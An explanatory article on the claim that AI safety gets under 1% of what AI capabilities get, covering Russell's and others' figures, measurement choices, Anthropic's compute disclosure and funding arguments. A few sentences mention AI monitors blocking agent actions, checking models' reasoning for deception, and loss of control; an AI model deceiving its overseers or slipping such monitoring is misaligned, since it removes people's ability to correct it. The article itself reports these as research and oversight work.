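# The ratio of AI safety spending to AI capabilities spending as an argument for more safety funding

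## The claim and the people who make it

AI safety is the work of making artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Companies, governments and charities pay for some of this work, but they spend far more on making AI systems more capable. Some researchers and campaigners, who usually put safety's share at under 1%, argue that this gap is itself a reason for safety to get more money, and from more kinds of funders.

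Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks are often associated with this argument. Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Both have warned about severe risks from AI, but the spending figures attributed to them are harder to trace to them than their reputations suggest.

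The safety-to-capabilities ratio is spending on AI safety divided by spending on making AI more capable over the same period. A ratio of 1% means one dollar goes to safety for every hundred that go to capabilities. Many writers give the inverse, 100 to 1.

### What the ratio counts

Capabilities spending, in the strict sense, is money or computing power used to make AI systems more capable, including researchers' salaries, data and the computation needed to train models. The term is also used more loosely for all investment in AI, much of which is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected capital expenditure on AI in the United States to exceed $600 billion in 2026. That figure is a convenient denominator for the ratio, but it overstates capabilities spending in the strict sense,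 because part of it pays for running models for customers and part pays for data centres that will still be in use years later.

Compute, the computing power that companies use to train, study and run AI models, raises the same difficulty. The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides a lab's compute into three uses: capability research, which advances the frontier; safety research, which builds knowledge that lowers later danger; and serving customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab gives 60% to customers, 38% to capability research and 2% to safety research. Safety research then gets 2% of the lab's total compute but 5% of its AI R&D compute, the part used for research and model development. An advocate could correctly quote either figure.

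Safety spending is less clearly defined than capabilities spending. A narrow count includes only research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. A broad count adds work on bias, content filters, security against hackers and much else that a company would do anyway to keep its customers. Reuters reported in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* that leading AI researchers had asked companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to "safety and ethical use", which is much broader than alignment.

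People also state the ratio in four different units, which they use interchangeably: money, researchers, papers and compute. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported a finding from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that safety made up 2% of AI research, measured by papers. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Knight Lee's open letter to policymakers, puts capabilities spending at 1,000 times alignment spending, so alignment spending is 0.1% of capabilities spending. The two figures differ by a factor of twenty but need not conflict. A safety paper may take three people and a modest amount of compute, while a billion dollars of chips yields no papers, and companies keep much of their best capability work to themselves. Headcounts mislead in a similar way, since they count a safety researcher with a laptop the same as a colleague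 with ten thousand chips to train on.

### What Russell and Hendrycks have said

None of Russell's traceable spending comparisons is between safety and capabilities. On 25 July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant kind of ability. The only source he gave, according to the transcript (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*), was "the numbers I've seen". He said the start-ups were getting about ten times as much as the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research across the sciences.

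For the same hearing, Russell also submitted *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), which gives a smaller sum and a better source. It cites an April 2023 *Financial Times* article by the venture capitalist Ian Hogarth, who reported that eight organisations had raised $20 billion in the first three months of the year to develop AGI, or less than $7 billion a month. Russell again called the total about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for the period. He repeated the $20 billion and the comparison that December in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, for a Senate forum on AI risk. The "ten times" is therefore well attested, and the monthly sum less so. Neither figure measures safety's share, because the Foundation funds physics, chemistry and biology as well as computing.

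In an interview in late 2025, Russell argued that investment in AI is like nothing else in history (Whitworth 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). The article compares a predicted £3 trillion of investment by 2028 with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for about $26 billion in today's money. This comparison, too, is about the size of the AI boom and does not include safety spending.

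People also attribute two much larger ratios to Russell, 2,000 to 1 and 10,000 to 1, but no first-hand source for either has turned up. He may still have used them, since he often speaks at length on podcasts, but anyone who wants to quote them should find a recording first.

Russell's remedy for the imbalance relies mainly on developers' own budgets rather than donations. At the 2023 hearing he said that no government agency could match the resources going into AI, and then asked how to direct that flow of money toward safety. He proposed a recall rule to the Senate. If a system broke the rules, regulators could pull it off the market until its maker showed that it would not break them again. A recall might put the company out of business, so the company would have a strong reason to pay for understanding its own product.

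In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) also called for a new research institute "of truly global scale and funding levels" and for new companies that would build provably safe AI on a scale comparable to the "unsafe" ones. Taken literally, the second request implies a ratio near one to one. Yet in the same talk he called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap. In his view, safety should be part of the design from the start, as it is in aviation and nuclear power, rather than added to a finished black box by a separate team. If the industry worked that way, nobody could cleanly separate safety budgets from capabilities budgets, and the ratio would lose most of its meaning.

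His most recent remark on the subject is about effort, not money. In a 2026 podcast that Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell reports that people inside AI companies say they are "not really even working on" the control problem (how to keep power over systems more capable than ourselves), because they have to release the next version before their competitors do. This is hearsay about unnamed staff. The large developers do employ safety researchers, so the remark is best read as a claim about one hard problem, not as a claim that companies spend nothing on safety.

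Less evidence links Hendrycks to the claim. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview on the website of a philanthropy that gave Hendrycks a fellowship in 2023, quotes a warning that the capabilities and risks of AI systems "can change very quickly". No first-hand source has been found for the statement that safety gets under 1%, with a date and a unit, or for a specific request from Hendrycks to funders. The search was much less thorough than the one for Russell's ratios, so a source for the figure may well exist. Until one is found, the figure is better quoted without his name.

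### Other versions of the claim

The 1% figure dates back to at least 2017. In a forum thread from that year, *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?*, a commenter wrote that AI research had "something like 100 times as much funding" as AI safety research, and found it odd to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure that the project does what it should. The estimate is now dated and had no visible source. It seems to be the commenter's own, but readers could easily attribute it to Russell, because it appears beside a quotation, apparently from him, to the effect that civil engineers have no separate name for building bridges that stay up.

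Lee's letter, whose newest reference dates from October 2024, is more explicit about its inputs. It puts worldwide alignment spending at $0.1–0.2 billion a year and capabilities spending at $200 billion to $600 billion or more. Those inputs give ratios from 1,000 to 1 to 6,000 to 1, so Lee's "1000x" is at the cautious end. The letter's headline number, 8,000 to 1, instead compares the American military budget with alignment funding.

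Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches the same conclusion by asking what it would be worth to avoid the danger, without comparing safety spending to capabilities spending. He says the right amount to spend on reducing AI risk is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford GSB, 2026). A forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten), divides the sums he recommends by actual safety spending, which was just over $100 million in 2024, and concludes that spending is too low by a factor of 3,000 to 15,000.

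Several of the large multiples quoted on this subject have nothing to do with capabilities spending. Russell, for example, was describing risk when he told Whitworth that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

| Multiple | Larger quantity | Smaller quantity | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Funding for AI research | Funding for AI safety research | Forum commenter, 2017 |
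| 1,000 | Capabilities spending | Alignment spending | Lee |
| 8,000 | US military budget | Alignment spending worldwide | Lee |
| 3,000–15,000 | Safety spending that Jones's model recommends for the US | Actual safety spending, 2024 | Forum post on Jones |
| 100,000–1,000,000 | Danger of current AI, in Russell's estimate | Danger that Russell would accept | Whitworth |

Only the top two rows are safety-to-capabilities ratios. A slightly careless writer could misreport one of the others as "10,000 to 1", but there is no evidence that the figure arose this way.

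### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for more funding runs like this:

1. Safety gets a tiny share of what AI capabilities get.
2. The risk from advanced AI is large.
3. So safety gets too little money.
4. So safety needs more money, from more varied funders.

The ratio is evidence only for step 1 on the list. Once each kind of spending is defined, a good measurement of the ratio would show whether step 1 is true.

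Step 2 needs evidence other than the ratio. Lee relies on a forecasting tournament held before ChatGPT's release. The median AI expert in the tournament estimated a 12% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions) estimated about 2%. Someone who thinks both estimates are absurdly high can accept the ratio without being alarmed by it.

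Most of the hidden premises are in the move to step 3, which assumes that the right share is larger than the current one and that spending reduces the risk. One reader of Lee's letter called its opening a non sequitur because the proper ratio of spending on two causes need not match the ratio of the risks. Lee replies that such a mismatch needs an explanation, and that anyone unsure whether money helps should still give weight to the chance that it does. Lee also adds the premise that safety and capabilities are in a race, which would make their relative funding matter. An extra $1 billion for each side would then add five to ten times the present alignment budget to alignment and at most half a percent to the capabilities budget. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio cannot show whether five times the money would buy anything like five times the progress.

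Step 4 contains two demands, and the second, for a variety of donors, has little to do with the ratio, because a field can depend on one donor however much money it has. The case for variety rests on who funds safety now. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, worries about a crash in the value of AI companies, because much safety funding depends on the wealth of their employees and on the OpenAI Foundation. Chen suspects that two other big donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz's fortune funds Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A commenter on Chen's notes replied that a crash might not matter so much, since money for safety would be worth less if AI had stalled.

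The other reason for variety is independence. At the 2023 hearing, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the U.S. Senate that the organisations building defences against rogue AI should be non-profit. Russell's International Association for Safe and Ethical AI takes no corporate gifts and relies on volunteers, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a question-and-answer session with him. Neither position depends on how small safety's share is. Someone who accepts step 3 could still reject step 4 as a plea to donors and prefer what Russell proposed to the Senate, a law that makes the developers themselves pay.

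## What has been counted, and what ratio results

Step 1 of the argument needs two totals for the same year, one for safety spending and one for capabilities spending. Nobody publishes a complete figure for either. Estimators build the safety total from grant records and guesses about what companies spend on safety. For the capabilities total, they usually use the capital expenditure that a few very large technology firms report for other reasons.

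### Adding up safety spending

Until about 2024, people estimating safety spending usually started with the databases in which philanthropic funders list their grants. They added up each year's grants for research on the risks of advanced AI and subtracted money that one fund had passed to another. They did not count work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or jobs. For 2023, this method gives about $46 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund is a small grantmaker that received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year, which would be counted twice without the subtraction.

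Companies did not itemise their safety budgets, so estimators worked from staff numbers. They guessed that between 25 and 95 people worked on safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up. They multiplied by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. The estimate came to about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The doubling was a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two non-profit research groups, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills.

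The estimate for universities was about $1 million in a normal year, plus $10 million in 2023 from a National Science Foundation programme that Open Philanthropy partly funded. With overlaps removed, all these estimates add up to a little under $120 million for 2023.

The company estimate is the weakest part of that sum, and it was probably too low even when it was made. Doubling a salary leaves roughly $300,000 per researcher for everything except pay, and someone who runs experiments on large models can spend far more than that on compute.

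Grant databases also record money when a funder awards it, not when the recipient spends it. Open Philanthropy's grants for 2021 include a five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. In the same year, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. If an estimator entered that gift under 2021, it would dwarf every other entry on the list, although the charity could have spent only a fraction of it that year.

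The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has published more recent figures. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (grants that bring people and organisations into the field). Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals exclude its biosecurity grants.

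The 2024 figure is larger than the "just over $100 million" that the forum post on Jones's model used for all safety spending in that year, probably because the two sums count different things. Coefficient Giving includes security and fieldbuilding, and a commitment can cover several years. Two examples it gives are more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If the 2026 total includes both grants, they add about $138 million to it, but the recipients will have only about $58 million a year to spend between them. The billion dollars for 2026 is therefore probably well above what grantees will spend from it that year.

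These commitments also leave out money from every other funder. Government spending is hard to add because governments announce it in lump sums for broad purposes. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Part of the taskforce's job was to coordinate policy with other countries, which a narrow count of safety research would exclude. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, put £117 million into doctoral training in AI in 2022, but "responsible and trustworthy" AI was only one of several priorities, alongside health, defence and the creative industries. In industry, OpenAI announced $10 million in safety grants in late 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the large developers set up, announced another $10 million. None of these sums provides a yearly series,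 so the ratios below use only Coefficient Giving's commitments and are too low because they omit the other funders.

### What to divide by

The most common denominator is the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' total for 2025 at about $410 billion. By October 2026, according to Fortune, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total as much as $740 billion.

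Coefficient Giving's $351 million is about 0.09% of the 2025 capital expenditure total, and its $1 billion for 2026 is about 0.14% of the planned total. The ratio rose by more than half in a year because the commitments nearly tripled while capital expenditure grew by about 80%, though multi-year grants may account for some of the rise.

Capital expenditure overstates capabilities spending, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an idea of how much. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, but roughly half of that was used for other purposes, such as serving Google's cloud customers and choosing what people see on Instagram. Together, the five best-equipped developers of frontier AI (the most capable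 general-purpose models) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. The one for OpenAI is the firmest, since the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw.

Halving the denominator is a crude correction that raises the 2025 ratio from 0.09% to 0.17%. The result is still too low as an estimate of safety's share of frontier work, because the labs use much of their own compute to answer customers' questions. The correction also assumes that a year's construction budget is split the same way as the chips already running, which is doubtful because OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the rest of the industry.

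Other errors understate capabilities spending instead. Capital expenditure leaves out researchers' salaries, data and electricity, and the four companies are not the only ones building. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is 0.1% of that sum.

The leading labs' spending on compute is a narrower denominator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent mainly from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their payments help fund data centres already included in those companies' capital expenditure, so adding the two figures together counts the same chips twice.

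According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Anthropic spent a little over 40% as much. The total is about $23 billion, and $351 million is 1.5% of that. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of that year and $6 billion in the second. If it continued to spend $6 billion a quarter, the two companies would spend about $71 billion for the year.

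| Coefficient Giving's commitments | Denominator | Year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $351 million | Capital expenditure of four companies, $410 billion | 2025 | 0.09% |
| $351 million | Half of that sum | 2025 | 0.17% |
| $351 million | Compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $23 billion | 2025 | 1.5% |
| $1 billion | Planned capital expenditure of four companies, up to $740 billion | 2026 | 0.14% |
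| $1 billion | AI capital expenditure worldwide, approaching $1 trillion | 2026 | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | Compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps $71 billion | 2026 | 1.4% |

It is safe to say that safety spending was under 1% of capital expenditure in 2025. To reach 1%, it would have had to be $4.1 billion, nearly twelve times what Coefficient Giving committed. But Coefficient Giving's commitments alone were at least 1% of the two labs' compute bills. This second comparison overstates safety's share because it leaves out salaries and the other developers, but it also understates it because the bills include the cost of serving customers.

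The trend also depends on the denominator. Between 2025 and 2026, safety spending rose relative to capital expenditure but stayed flat or fell slightly relative to the two labs' compute bills. It fell further relative to those bills if Anthropic's spending kept rising after the second quarter.

### Safety's share of compute inside one company

All six of those ratios leave out what AI companies themselves spend on safety. Anthropic partly filled this gap in September 2026 by publishing a figure for its own compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute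 between 13 and 20 July 2026. If everything else in that budget was capabilities work, the ratio of safety to capabilities compute was about 6.4%, or one to sixteen.

That is about seventy times the 0.09% above, but the two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Coefficient Giving's total excludes Anthropic's spending on its own research, and Anthropic's percentage excludes donations to charities and universities. Their denominators differ just as much, since one covers the construction budgets of four giant companies and the other the research compute of a single lab.

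A rough conversion into dollars suggests how much spending the money ratios leave out. If Anthropic was still spending about $6 billion a quarter on compute in July, and half of that went to research and development, six per cent of the $3 billion would be $180 million a quarter, or $720 million a year. The one-half share is an assumption made only for this calculation. The annual figure would be more than twenty times the old combined estimate for four companies, and not far short of Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026. Adding it to the numerator would raise the 2026 ratio from 0.14% to about 0.23% of planned capital expenditure. The share would still be tiny, but counting only philanthropic grants may leave out close to half of the safety money.

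The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate, although the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside. It covers only one week, so it cannot show a trend, and that week may not be typical, since a large training run starting or finishing changes the denominator a good deal. Anthropic reportedly counted work with both safety and capabilities purposes as capabilities, and left out safeguard classifiers, the models that screen customers' use of its products for misuse. Both choices lower the figure. The estimate also covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI, Google or Meta may devote a larger or smaller share to safety.

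Compute is also an imperfect measure of safety work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure, relays Anthropic's caution that safety's share of compute does not represent the whole effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team that spends a month reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception may use very little compute. By headcount or payroll, safety's share of Anthropic's research could be well above 6%.

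The disclosure contains a second percentage that is easy to confuse with the first. EconoTimes describes it as the share of AI R&D compute that went to research driven by AI, about 12%. Press accounts disagree about what this number measures, so it should not be used to calculate safety's share.

### One set of books, two answers

Even with a company's full accounts on the table, two honest readers could arrive at different ratios. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, and they include an invented example of such a disclosure:

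| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% |

The same allocation of the company's compute gives different ratios depending on what is counted. If non-capabilities R&D is treated as the safety budget, dividing it by all R&D gives 4 out of 68, or about 6%. If classifiers also count as safety because they exist to prevent harm, adding them to both numbers gives 8 out of 72, or about 11%. Dividing by the company's total compute instead gives 4% or 8%.

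The classifiers can reasonably be counted as safety spending or left out. They stop people from using a model to build weapons or break into computers, which is safety in the ordinary sense. But they are also a running cost of selling the product, and that cost rises with the number of customers whether or not anyone learns how to control a more capable system. It therefore belongs in an estimate of how much a company spends on preventing harm today, but not in an estimate of how fast knowledge about safety is growing, which is closer to what Gan models.

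The 4% for non-capabilities R&D is also an imprecise measure of safety work. Dean and Larsen define the category as R&D compute with minimal side effects on capabilities, which can include product work as well as safety work. If product work accounted for one of those four percentage points, safety's share of R&D compute would fall from 6% to about 4%.

### Work that serves both ends

The larger difficulty is research that makes a system safer and more capable at once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer, is the standard example. OpenAI researchers helped develop it to get AI systems to do what people want, and people in the field count it among the company's contributions to safety. It also helped turn a program that only continued text into a chatbot the public would pay for.

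Spending on monitoring AI agents could also count as either safety or capabilities. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor had blocked about 0.002% of the actions. The monitor guards against dangerous behaviour, but it also lets the company hand more of its research to agents, which speeds up development of the next model.

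Dean and Larsen count all such work as capabilities. Their definition covers any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean toward a broad definition. They want one that a law or voluntary pledge could use to limit capabilities work, and a company under such a limit would have an incentive to relabel its projects as safety. They would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities than leave work that speeds up AI outside the limit.

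Westover and Sheffield exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capabilities total, so that companies can still use their remaining compute to improve safety and to give outsiders access to their models. They point out that the simplest rule to enforce would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, however it is classified. This makes sense for a limit on compute, but a safety project that runs mostly on people's time barely counts.

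These rules are sensible for a speed limit but would make a poor survey of how much a company does for safety. Suppose, to use another invented number, that 10 of the 64 points of capabilities R&D in Dean and Larsen's example went to training methods that make a model both more honest and more useful. Under their definition, safety's share of R&D compute stays at 6%. If those 10 points counted as safety, the share would be 14 out of 68, or about 21%. A company that wanted to look responsible would count them as safety, while a regulator worried about evasion would use Dean and Larsen's definition. Splitting each project between safety and capabilities seems fairer, but someone would have to decide what fraction of an experiment was for safety, and the researchers who ran it may not know.

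## The case that safety is underfunded and needs more funders

Whether 0.1% or 6% is too little depends on how much would be enough. Advocates have tried to work that out from the value governments place on a life, from minimum shares of a lab's compute or research budget, and from what donors spend on other global dangers. They also make a separate argument about who should pay.

### What a 1% risk is worth

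To decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, US agencies price small changes in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, about $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same value to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. American output per person is about $86,000 a year, so if the country faced a 1% chance of everyone dying, it should be willing to give up more than a year's output to avoid it.

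The $100,000 covers decades of remaining life, while the $86,000 is a single year's output. Jones therefore spreads the payment over the ten to twenty years before the danger arrives, which makes it 5% to 10% of income a year. Spending that much would be sensible if it removed the whole risk, but it probably would not.

To allow for this, Jones builds a model in which society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk of one catastrophe, which either happens or does not at the end of a fixed period. In the baseline, the period is ten years and the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. In symbols:

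risk after spending = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ, where n is the number of years' worth of GDP spent

One year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second lowers it to about 0.63%. The best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, per year |
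|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

If spending were one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best share would be zero. Because the true values are unknown, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was zero in a third of them, at least 1% of GDP in 65%, and in between in only about 2%. Stanford GSB puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones assumed the range for effectiveness because there is no record of large-scale spending on AI risk from which to estimate it.

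Jones uses Covid to show that spending on this scale has a precedent. Jones roughly estimates that the pandemic killed 0.3% of people infected or exposed to its risk. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid that risk. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. The 4% was also lost output, not a research budget. Jones's suggestions for reducing AI risk include slowing down and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research, and much of their cost would also be lost output. It is therefore misleading to treat the whole gap between Jones's totals and today's safety grants as a shortage of grants.

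The recommended shares are also hard to reconcile with the value the model places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $136,000. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as only one. If it counted all ten, even the first dollars spent in the baseline would return about 40 cents each, so the best budget would be zero. A larger risk could still justify spending. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other assumptions unchanged, the first dollars would return about $2 each.

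Advocates can make a more robust argument without the model, using the same dollar value per life. At $10 million each, about 340 million American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by three in ten million. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". One year of that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance by three in 100,000. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would only have to believe that $100 billion would remove about 1/300 of it.

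A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected that money can save lives far more cheaply elsewhere. Charities recommended by GiveWell, which rates charities on cost-effectiveness, save a life for about $5,000, or 2,000 times less than $10 million. The post's author, who is not Jones, replied that the paper is for policymakers and does not try to rank causes. The paper uses the government's own price for a life and counts only American lives over the next 20 years.

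That reply works for a finance ministry, but not for a philanthropist, who can send the money anywhere. A better answer is that the factor of 2,000 compares two different things. The $5,000 is what it costs to save a life, while the $10 million is the most a government would pay to save one. AI safety's cost per life saved could be lower or higher than either figure. $1 billion spent on safety would match GiveWell's charities if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 40,000, counting all eight billion people alive today.

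### Setting a minimum share

Other advocates propose a share without a cost-benefit analysis. In the largest well-known request, reported by Reuters, a group of leading researchers including Yoshua Bengio asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is at least one dollar for every two spent on other research. Anthropic's ratio in July 2026, measured by compute, was about one to sixteen. The researchers' standing gives their request weight, but nobody seems to have published a calculation showing why the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half.

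In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team that would work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The pledge excluded compute acquired later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of it.

The team apparently did not get even the promised 20%, according to people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Quartz, relaying the same reporting, says OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI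 was folding the team into its broader research.

Much of this comes from unnamed insiders. The team also lasted less than one year of the four-year pledge, so a slow start alone would not have broken the promise. Repeated refusals are harder to excuse. OpenAI published no figures that would have let outsiders check whether it was keeping the pledge, and a promised minimum share does little unless someone outside the company can see the accounts.

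OpenAI has since given another 20% figure, which is unrelated to the pledge. It refers to the extra computing needed to run the company's new monitoring, not to a research budget (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes committing 25% of compute to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety accounts for roughly 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points, and admits that this is heavily simplified. What the post calls the worst AI attack so far did $3–6 billion in damage. On ptd's assumption, 36 more points would multiply that by about 150, bringing it close to the $700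 billion that the post gives for the Chernobyl disaster, which may be why the threshold is 205.

The nuclear analogy supports a large safety budget better than it supports 25% in particular. A nuclear plant's safety share is the result of what it costs to meet rules about containment and cooling. Regulators did not start from a percentage. AI has few comparable rules, so a lab could spend a quarter of its compute on safety without anyone knowing whether that was enough. The post itself calls 25% obviously insufficient.

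The same percentage can also be a much stricter requirement. *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives 25% of compute as an example of a minimum share for safety research that outsiders can inspect. It also sets a minimum of 70% for serving outside users. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including capability research, so safety research would get at least five times as much compute as capability research.

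Labs can take extra safety compute from serving customers instead of from capability research. In Gan's simulations, doing this, and taking more of the compute early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the starting risk is higher. Cutting capability research as well improves either result by no more than about one percentage point. These figures come from a calibrated model, not measurements, but they suggest that a lab could raise safety's share substantially while developing new capabilities on the same schedule.

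### The comparison with climate change

Philanthropists gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That would put AI safety giving at $450 million to $750 million, several times the $168 million that Coefficient Giving itself committed that year. Either other donors gave far more than the usual lists show, or the estimate uses a broader definition of safety. The gap between climate and AI safety giving would be wider under a narrower definition.

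The comparison has also quickly become outdated. If climate giving stayed at its 2023 level, Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026 would by itself bring the multiple down to between 9 and 15. The comparison also covers only donations, which are a small part of what the world spends on climate change. It is mainly useful for showing that philanthropists can give more than $9 billion a year to address a single global risk. Whether AI deserves as much depends on how dangerous it is compared with climate change, and a donor who thinks climate change is more dangerous could accept the multiple of 20 without wanting to change it.

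### Why it matters who pays

Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund Coefficient Giving, does not pay for every grant that Coefficient Giving likes. For example, it may not want to support some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. The source of money also matters more to a policy group than to a laboratory buying chips, because the wrong donor can weaken the group. A right-of-centre think tank is more persuasive with recognisably right-of-centre backers, and a group lobbying in Brussels benefits from European ones.

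Many grantees also want any single donor to supply only a minority of their budget, so an outside gift can act as a matching grant. If a group will take no more from Good Ventures than from everyone else combined, a new $1 from another donor lets it accept another $1 from Good Ventures. The net gain is less than $2, because Good Ventures would probably have spent its dollar on something else, perhaps also AI safety.

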